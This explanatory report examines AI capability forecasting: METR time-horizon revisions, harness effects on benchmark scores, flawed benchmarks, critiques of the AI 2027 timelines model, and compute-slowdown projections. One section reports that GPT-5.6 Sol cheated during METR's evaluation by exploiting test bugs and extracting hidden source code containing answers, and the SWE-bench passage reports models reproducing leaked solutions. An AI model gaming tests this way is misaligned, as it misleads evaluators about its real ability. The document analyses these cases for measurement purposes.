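METR's January 2026 revision of its task suite shows how much the tasks affect the trend. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the old suite and 61 times on the new one. The two models came out about 29 months apart, so the revision shortened the doubling time between them from about 188 days to about 148.

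Such shifts largely explain why the new suite gives a shorter doubling time since 2023, though the two fits also used slightly different sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it says is natural without rigid criteria for choosing tasks. It also replaced the software that runs the tests. METR found that this accounted for a small share of the overall change, but it could matter for a single model. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with the old software and 164 with the new.

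METR changed the suite again in November 2026. Newsroom America reports that the update adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. A forecaster who adds the new horizons to the old series without adjustment will mistake some of the effect of the new tasks for a change in AI progress.

### Two meanings of 80% success

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An 80% horizon of one hour could therefore mean that the model succeeds 80% of the time on a one-hour task of average difficulty for its length (the "typical" sense), or that it has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task picked at random (the "marginal" sense).

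Suppose a model's success rates on three tasks of the same length are 97%, 80% and 35%, and the 80% task is of average difficulty. The typical success rate is 80%, but the average is 71%. The success rate on an easier task can be at most 20 points above 80%, while the rate on a harder one can be up to 80 points below it. The model therefore averages 80% only on shorter tasks, so its marginal horizon is shorter than its typical one. At 50%, if easy and hard tasks are equally common, the differences above and below balance and the two horizons are the same.

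The Bayesian reanalysis discussed in the previous section found that, among tasks of the same length, a one-standard-deviation increase in difficulty had the same effect as making the task 4.7 times longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR had published an estimate of about 15 minutes.

The reanalysis described METR's figure as roughly typical. A METR researcher replied that it is closer to marginal, because the logistic fit pools all attempts at all tasks of a given length, and METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length. The reanalysis's author withdrew the "typical" label but also doubted that the figure was marginal.

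A statistician who works with METR also built a model with the marginal definition, and its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's. The statistician suggested that the difference from the reanalysis came from tasks whose human times were only estimated. The reanalysis treated errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, while the statistician calculated horizons from tasks with measured times. So two analysts can both use the marginal definition and still get results above and below METR's figure.

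The definition affects forecast dates less than it affects the horizons themselves. With an even mix of its two superexponential curves, the reanalysis predicts an 80% horizon of 125 years by about June 2030 under the typical definition and April 2031 under the marginal one.

### Cheating and harnesses

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same type of agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts.

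| Cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting these attempts as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding a loophole as equal to doing the work. Excluding them left METR with no data for several long tasks that are especially informative about a model this capable. The lowest and highest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at the 89-day rate.

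METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on the trend may be sensible in a risk assessment, but a forecaster who then cites METR's conclusion as evidence that the trend has continued is arguing in a circle.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that presents a test to a model and controls what the model can remember between steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness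 preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two best scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is almost as large when both use the maximum setting, at 62.7% and 98.6%.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. Both aims are reasonable, but scores from one harness can't be compared with scores from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so 37 points of the 92-point gap came from the change of harness.

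Sol would probably have gained from the other harness too. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining reasoning and condensing histories raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra's 99.9% is from a different, semi-private set of games, so even the 38.3% is not directly comparable with it.

### Corrected and abandoned tests

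Some tests contain errors that hold scores down. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42% of problems had errors. In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43 of the original 50.

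Suppose a model had solved 20 of the original 50 problems, none of them among the seven that Epoch removed. The removals alone would raise its score from 40% to 47%, and the corrections could raise it further. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar. The old scores therefore remain useful for ranking models, but a trend that joins them to the new ones includes a jump unrelated to AI progress. Forecasters can instead use Epoch's new scores for a selection of older models on the corrected problems.

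A faulty test can also make progress seem to level off. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 problems from real software projects, and the benchmark runs tests on each fix. Over six months, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. Engineers found serious faults in 82 of these (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. The 82 problems make up 16% of the full set, so if no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 84%. A logistic curve fitted to the scores might level off near 84%, but that ceiling would reflect faults in the benchmark rather than a limit on the models' ability.

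The audit also found that leaked answers had raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and all the models OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. Because faulty tests had also lowered scores, the net error may have differed from one model to the next. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

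OpenAI reports that the best score on the public part of that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too and, according to The Decoder, found that roughly 30% of the tasks were flawed and withdrew its recommendation. If that share holds for the public tasks, the best model must have passed at least a third of the flawed ones, so a forecaster can't subtract the flawed tasks and treat 70% as the highest possible score. The Decoder also reports that another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

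### What must match before comparing two scores

The difference between two scores can count as progress only if both use the same test version, success level, scoring rule, harness and task set. METR's first time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, and its standard figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours, or 2.3 times as long. A reviewer would check that all five conditions match before counting that increase as progress.

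- The test versions differ. Claude Opus 4.5's 289 minutes came from the original suite. It had 320 on the revised one, before the March correction, which may have cut that by up to 20%. Depending on the size of the cut, Sol's horizon is between 2.1 and 2.6 times as long.
- The success level is 50% for both. If one figure were an 80% horizon, the reviewer could convert it only with that model's own slope.
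- The scoring rule makes an enormous difference for Sol. If cheating counted as success, its horizon would be at least 50 times the 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.
- The harness may differ, since METR changed its testing software between the two suites. On the original tasks, that change alone moved Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 270.
- The task set should include the public tasks for both models or for neither. Leaving them out cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, so the reviewer would want private-only figures for both models here too.

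The best remedy for a mismatch is to rerun the older model under the newer conditions. If that model is no longer available, the reviewer should start a new series and not draw a trend line across the break.

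## The AI 2027 timelines model checked against its own code

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, along with a statistical model meant to show why that date was plausible. The model's code was public, so readers could compare the simulation with its written description. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal did this and found assumptions that the text had left out or described poorly. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts part of the critique and disputes the rest.

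### The April 2025 model

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predict when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. By their definition, the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Each copy must do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition does not require the AI to choose which experiments to run.

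The first method extends METR's time horizons. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and stops at the horizon each forecaster thinks a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median for that horizon is ten years of working time, and Jurkovic's is six weeks. The method then adds about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release.

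The second method, called benchmarks and gaps, starts from the point when AI scores 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate this score is about what the best human could do in eight hours per problem. The method then adds time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and the real job, such as larger codebases and work without ready-made tests. Lifland's medians are 18 months for the gap in task length and 24.5 months for all the others, measured at the 2024 pace of progress.

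With Lifland's inputs, the first method gave a median of August 2027 and the second gave December 2028. His overall median was 2030, because he expected factors outside the models to cause delays.

### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth in the time horizon, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to something slower than exponential. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, then n doublings take

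t = 4.5 · (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 · (1 − 0.9^n) months

However many doublings there are, t stays below 45 months. Solving for the horizon gives

horizon = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.58

which becomes infinite at t = 45. If the clock starts on 1 April 2025, that is 1 January 2029. The table compares the two main cases before any other adjustment, with a working year of 2,000 hours.

| 80% horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
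|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 23 months | 18 months |
| 1 working month | 42 months | 28 months |
| 1 working year | 58 months | 34 months |
| 10 working years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 working years | 103 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | never | 45 months |

The text contained no such equation, so titotal derived it from the code and found that the date of infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% figure. An AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same day as one that started at 15 minutes. A Reddit user tried this in the full simulation, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

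The AI Futures Project replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. In its view, the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, not on the date. By that rule, an AI with a starting horizon of one millisecond would need about 36 months for its first doubling. The rule is reasonable, but it means users can't change the starting horizon without also changing the first doubling time, a restriction missing from the original text.

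The April model also treated the 10% as certain. With 8%, the curve reaches infinity after 56 months, and with 15% after 30.

### Why the "exponential" case accelerates

In the exponential case, the doubling time is constant only if research continues at its 2024 pace. The code then assumes that AI speeds up the research. If x is the share of the required progress already made, the code calculated the speed of algorithmic research, with Lifland's median values, as

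speed = 1.1 · (8.5 / 1.1)^x

In the model, algorithmic research starts at 1.1 times its 2024 pace and reaches 8.5 times that pace when the superhuman coder arrives. The code averages this multiplier with 1 to get the pace of AI progress as a whole, because AI coders don't make computing power grow faster. Halfway to the target, algorithmic research runs at 3.06 times its 2024 pace, so AI progress as a whole runs at about twice its 2024 pace.

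So the time horizon grows superexponentially in calendar time even in the case labelled exponential. A reader who saw a 45% chance of superexponential growth would have underestimated how much of the forecast relied on acceleration. The AI Futures Project has since added a note that the labels apply before AI automates any research.

To test the speed formula, titotal ran it backwards (a backcast) and got a research speed of about 0.6 for 2022. If 1 means research without AI, this would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that they had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

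The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain over research without AI, then add 1:

speed = 1 + 0.1 · (7.5 / 0.1)^x

This gives 1.87 at the halfway point and never falls below 1. The next table applies both formulas to Lifland's median values, including the four months for cost and speed but not the smaller adjustments.

| Growth in the time horizon | Progress needed at 2024 pace | Calendar time with the bug | Calendar time as intended |
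|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 77 months | 40 months | 50 months |
| Superexponential | 41 months | 21 months | 27 months |

The fix adds six to ten months here, consistent with the AI Futures Project's report that it adds nine months to the median of the full simulation.

titotal also backcast the time horizons themselves. The superexponential curve missed METR's past measurements badly, while the exponential one did better. When the AI Futures Project repeated the test without the bug, the superexponential curve fitted well and the exponential one missed the earliest points. It admits that the good fit was partly luck, because nobody had run the test before publication. A backcast tests every part of a model at once, so a poor result does not show that the growth function is at fault.

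The AI Futures Project also argues that backcasts of time horizons should not constrain a forecast much, because METR's data are few and noisy and trends can change. This is a fair defence of a curve that doesn't fit GPT-3, but not of the research speed of 0.6, which contradicted the forecasters' own beliefs about 2022.

### The saturation date and the time-horizon trend

The text on the second method describes a logistic curve fitted to the best RE-Bench scores, which predicts a score of 1.5 in 2026. But titotal did not find this fit in the code. The simulation instead used 80% ranges that the forecasters chose, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. At first titotal said that the text omitted these ranges, but withdrew the claim because a table lists them. The AI Futures Project says that the fit informed the ranges, and has added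 a sentence saying so.

The forecasters fitted the curve with an assumed ceiling of about 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve had already almost levelled off, and Lifland gives its maximum as 0.5. The forecasters' guess is easier to defend than titotal's estimate, since a tenth of human attempts had scored above roughly 1.2. But they wrote that changing the ceiling made little difference. That was true only within the range they had tried, because AI would never reach the target with a ceiling below 1.5.

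A more serious problem is that the second method's inputs don't fit together. Lifland's median inputs, with titotal's reading of his saturation date, amount to the following:

- The 80% horizon is 15 minutes in April 2025 and doubles every 4.5 months.
- AI saturates RE-Bench about 22 months later, with an 80% horizon of about 2.7 hours.
- From then on, the horizon doubles every three months.

Growth from 15 minutes to 2.7 hours takes about 3.5 doublings, so the average doubling time over 22 months is 6.3 months, not 4.5. In the exponential case, the horizon therefore grows more slowly than the current trend until RE-Bench is saturated, then suddenly grows twice as fast. With inputs from Jurkovic, the other forecaster, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months before saturation, so the model had the opposite mismatch.

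The AI Futures Project answers that the second method measures horizons against top experts, who work faster than METR's participants. A top-expert horizon of 2.7 hours might be five times as long on METR's scale. That would lower Lifland's average doubling time to about 3.7 months, so his 6.3 months came largely from a definition missing from the text until December 2025. The change of definition doesn't explain why the doubling time should also drop to three months in the exponential case. The AI Futures Project concedes that this drop was a poor compromise between the growth cases but says it had little effect on the result.

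The estimate of the gap for larger codebases also conflicts with the model's superexponential case. Lifland assumed a doubling time of three months, the same as at saturation. By the time the AI reached this gap, it would have gone through about five more doublings, which in the superexponential case would have cut the doubling time to 1.8 months. The AI Futures Project says this criticism might be right, and its later model no longer estimates the gaps one by one.

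### A graph the model did not produce

*AI 2027* also included a graph in which the 80% time horizon climbs to several years by March 2027. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the figure in the model was 10%. When titotal could not find the graph in the simulation code, Lifland confirmed that it came from elsewhere. He then plotted the simulation runs in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027 and agreed that the published curve was not representative of them.

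The graph had other faults. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. Months later, the AI Futures Project discovered that the code for the curve applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm rather than to doublings of the horizon itself.

By then Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had posted versions of the graph with results from newer AI models and said that these fitted the prediction, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to call. The AI Futures Project argues that the mistake made its case look weaker, because the drawn curve was higher in 2025 than the model's central path and the new results would have looked even more impressive against the real forecast. But it grants that these results are mostly evidence about how fast the horizon doubles, not about whether the doubling time shrinks.

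### Six futures from the same measurements

To show how little the past data constrain the forecast, titotal drew six curves, each of which fits the data if you find some excuse to ignore the points that don't fit. The table gives the date when each curve reaches the horizon that Jurkovic or Lifland thought a superhuman coder needs.

| Story behind the curve | Jurkovic's six weeks | Lifland's ten years |
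|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time, and early data don't count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* superexponential case, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The 2024–2025 pace continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually, as in the whole series | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | never | never |

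titotal endorsed none of these. The AI Futures Project liked the exercise and said it would have been at home on its own blog. The two sides disagree about what to do next. titotal would rather make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty than publish another model. The AI Futures Project replies that people who choose a degree or a career already act on some guess about AI, and that a flawed model supplemented by judgment is better than judgment alone.

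### From August 2027 to November 2029

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, the changes together moved the first method's median 18 months later, from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest shift, 13 months, came from accounting for diminishing returns, since research gets harder as the easy improvements run out.

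The bug fix added nine months, so the median with all corrections was November 2029. According to the AI Futures Project, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each and described such revisions as normal in a young field.

A 30% chance is still high enough to matter for planning. But correcting how the model treated research moved the median from 28 months after April 2025 to 55 months, with no new evidence about AI. Lifland's overall median of 2030 held up better than either method's output.

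The May version also made acceleration more likely in the long run. The chance that doubling times shrink from the start fell to 25%, but in most other runs they begin to shrink at some longer horizon. By titotal's count, about 90% of runs eventually become superexponential, even before AI speeds up research.

### Two arguments for shrinking doubling times

The AI Futures Project now thinks 45% was too low a weight for superexponential growth. It considers the recent acceleration in METR's data weak evidence and relies instead on two conceptual arguments.

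One argument starts with an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length, which would have an infinite time horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build it, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR's time-horizon paper makes the same argument about AGI.

As an illustration, the AI Futures Project imagines human coders who work 100 times faster than normal. In the time allowed for a task, they could try it 100 times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

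1 − (1 − p)^100

This is above 80% whenever p exceeds about 1.6%, whatever the length of the task. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the coders can tell when an attempt has worked. Both assumptions are doubtful for a multi-year project with a vague goal.

The argument also doesn't determine when the acceleration begins. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before AI outperforms people on tasks of every length. The AI Futures Project considers such a late, sharp change unlikely, but offers little evidence about the timing.

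The other argument is that long tasks mostly call for the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, while short tasks call for many kinds of specialised knowledge. Improvement in these shared skills should carry over from one long task to another, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should take less progress than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

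titotal doubts that this holds for language models, which learn from examples and have far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. titotal also asks what could take an AI from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, as the superexponential curve implies. AI's own contribution to research can't be the answer, because the model counts it separately.

Lifland tested the curve against his own intuitions. Without looking at what his answers would imply, he estimated how much harder some doublings are than others. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes 0.93 times as much progress as the last. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied a factor of 0.7. The April model used 0.9 throughout, which by his estimates is too aggressive for short tasks and too cautious for long ones. He calls these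 estimates weak evidence, but there is little other evidence available.

The model's supporters once made a third argument, that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this supports the opposite conclusion, and the AI Futures Project dropped the argument. If older models were released seven months after training and newer ones after one month, their release dates are closer together than their training dates, so a chart of release dates makes progress look faster than it was.

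### Human time or intrinsic difficulty

Part of the dispute over infinite horizons comes from two meanings of task length. The AI Futures Project defines a task's length as the time people need to complete it. Some of its critics have in mind an intrinsic property of the task, such as its number of steps.

An AI that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps finishes 22-step tasks about 80% of the time. Halving the error rate doubles the task length at this success rate to 44 steps, and only an error rate of zero would make it infinite. If the error rate halves at a steady pace, this length grows exponentially. Under the human-relative definition, however, the AI is allowed as much time as people took. An AI that works much faster than people can start again after a mistake, so it might succeed 80% of the time on tasks of any length that people can manage.

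A forecaster who predicts exponential growth in steps may therefore agree with one who predicts superexponential growth in human time. They contradict each other only if they also assume that human time stays proportional to the number of steps.

METR's data are in human time, which favours the AI Futures Project's definition. But the AI Futures Project also requires the AI to be at least as fast as a typical human coder at the company and to use no more than a proportionate share of the company's computing power, and METR imposes neither condition. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, so the longer tasks the argument depends on don't yet exist.

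The definition also affects conversions between measures. The AI Futures Project expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute while the time horizon grows superexponentially. If both are right, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to fewer index points than the last, which conflicts with the fixed rate of five points per doubling that Naam cites.

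### The AI Futures Model and its record

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model. The new model drops RE-Bench and merges the two methods into one. Its simulations begin in 2012, so each run can be compared with the past. The main milestone is now the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is somewhat weaker than the superhuman coder.

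Readers can change the model's inputs on its website, including how fast doubling times shrink. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, switching from superexponential to exponential growth moved the forecast for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. The new model also assumes that AI speeds up research much less before it can do all the coding. This was the main reason Lifland's forecast for the superhuman coder became three to five years later.

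The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

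In a later update, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It therefore adds two other ways to set the target. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which it prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today, with a doubling time of five months, and thinks an automated coder needs 20. That takes

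5 · log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

or until the first half of 2028. The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff survey suggests 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would lengthen it to 44. The required level matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months.

All three methods give similar dates, and the AI Futures Project finds this somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters.

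The April 2025 model's near-term forecast has been close so far. For February 2026, ten months after publication, its exponential case predicted an 80% horizon of 70 minutes and its superexponential case predicted 78 minutes, before any research speed-up. METR's standard figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, is about 70 minutes. However, METR had changed its test suite since the forecast was published, and its error bars are far too wide to tell the two cases apart.

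In an earlier check, the AI Futures Project used GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes on 7 August 2025 to calculate a doubling time of about four months since the forecast's publication on 1 April. It mistakenly counted 3.2 months between the two dates instead of 4.2. With the correct count, the doubling time is about 5.3 months.

The AI Futures Project also grades the scenario itself. In early 2026, it estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Its later estimate is 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it includes and how it combines them. Between the two estimates, it removed some older predictions and changed how it scored research uplift, so the higher figure doesn't by itself show that progress sped up. The scenario correctly predicted that coding automation would be the main development of early 2026. It wrongly predicted that in mid-2026 China would be merging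 its AI projects into a national effort and the leading American company would be secure against major criminal hackers.

The later update also corrected an assumption that not all the forecasters had shared. The documentation implied that their dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of them had assumed there would be none. The AI Futures Project now states that all its forecast dates are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible.

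## Capability trends that depend on continued growth in computing power

If METR's time-horizon trend is to continue to 2030, certain inputs have to keep growing, most obviously computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and names electric power, capital and the size of the economy as possible limits. In 2025, OpenAI projected that its own compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. Anyone who accepts both the trend and such a projection has to explain what will compensate for the slower growth in compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates what happens to the trend if nothing compensates for it.

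### From compute growth to horizon growth

The argument starts from the observation that time horizons and the compute developers spent on research and training each grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. For OpenAI, the two lines have nearly the same slope on a logarithmic plot, so if the horizon doubles every seven months, compute does too, growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

Their model has two equations:

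horizon = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A · C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. In the equation for algorithmic progress, E is the compute spent on experiments, λ sets how much it helps to run more experiments, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so algorithms settle into growing at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

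growth of horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

Horizon growth and g were both constant from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. This makes F a power law, and horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth. With the paper's estimates of γ ≈ 0.454 and λ/β ≈ 0.95, the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute.

The historical data can't confirm that this relationship is causal. Compute growth never slowed during the period, so nobody has seen what happens to the horizon when it does. Staff, revenue and many other things at AI companies also grew exponentially in those years.

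### The check on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that γ is constant when the algorithms stay the same. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The researchers inferred Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

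A single slope for all 30 data points explained most of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark (R² = 0.906), but the points levelled off at the top. This is possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest had too little text for its size. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the amount a well-proportioned training run would need to reach the same error, R² rose to 0.949.

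They call this evidence limited because it covers only two families and some bending remains. The check also tests only half of the model, because a constant γ describes how compute turns into ability with given algorithms. The result would have been the same whether compute or researchers had produced those algorithms.

### What a slowdown does to the dates

Suppose growth in compute slows from fourfold a year to twofold. Compute then doubles once a year instead of twice, so its logarithmic growth rate halves. In the model, horizon growth also halves, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 14.

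The delay depends on how many doublings remain when the slowdown begins. If it begins after 28 months, the horizon has already doubled four times. A milestone that started six doublings away has two left, which take 28 months instead of 14. One that started nine doublings away has five left, which take 70 months instead of 35. The delay is 14 months for the nearer milestone and 35 months for the farther one.

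Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on the OpenAI spending projections that Efrati and Muppidi reported in September 2025 in *OpenAI's $350 Billion Computing Cost Problem*. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend, because 80% horizons are shorter today and need more doublings to reach one month.

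OpenAI's projections end in 2030, and the study assumes that compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. Much of the delay therefore falls in years that OpenAI did not forecast, and the length of the delay depends on the growth projected for a single year, the last in the company's financial plan.

Accounting for the remaining bend in the Llama and Qwen data would make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute rises, the fit improved only slightly, to an R² of 0.972, but the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% grew from two years to seven.

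### OpenAI's larger spending plans

OpenAI has since planned to spend much more. In early 2026, The Information reported a forecast of $665 billion for running and training AI through 2030. In July, Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal figure of $750 billion. In September, CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) reported a figure of $856 billion for computing power and infrastructure.

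These figures don't show that plans grew between July and September. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the September report is based on a July presentation. Stan also compares the presentation's figure with a public target of about $600 billion from February, but warns that the categories may differ.

A larger total doesn't by itself shorten the delay either, because the model is based on growth rates. If OpenAI spent 29% more every year, raising the total from $665 billion to $856 billion, compute would be about a third of a doubling higher but would grow no faster. The milestones would arrive a few months earlier.

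A reviewer needs yearly figures to estimate growth. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI's early-2026 plan put training costs at $32 billion in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. That leaves about $343 billion for 2028 to 2030. Spending would double in 2027 and then grow by only about 31% a year.

The table applies the proportional model to each plan. It assumes that training keeps its two-thirds share of the total and that all the extra money arrives after 2027, the most favourable case for fast growth. It also assumes that the horizon grows as fast as compute and that computing power per dollar grows 1.5 times a year, a figure from Google DeepMind's report. The last column starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026 and keeps the seven-month doubling time until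 the end of 2027.

| Plan through 2030 | Training spending, 2028–2030 | Yearly growth in spending | Horizon doubling time | One-month horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $665 billion | $343 billion | 1.31 times | 12 months | December 2031 |
| $750 billion | $399 billion | 1.40 times | 11 months | August 2031 |
| $856 billion | $469 billion | 1.51 times | 10 months | April 2031 |
| Enough to keep the old pace | $1,133 billion | 2.19 times | 7 months | April 2030 |

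Even in this favourable case, the larger plans cut the delay only from about 20 months to 12. Keeping the old pace would take more than twice the training budget that the largest plan implies.

The 50% milestone changes much more. Opus 4.6 already had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so at the old pace the horizon would be only half a doubling short of one month at the end of 2027, and even the smallest plan would delay the milestone by less than three months. The original four-year delay came from a lower starting point and a sharper slowdown, so it is out of date as an estimate. A forecaster who expects the newest models to fall back to the long-run trend would still find a delay longer than three months.

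The extra money may not go to training at all. Quartz (2026) attributes the July increase to new deals with cloud providers, and much of that capacity could serve customers. The two-thirds share is at least close to the recent split in spending, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6 billion on compute in 2024, including $1.8 billion on running models for users.

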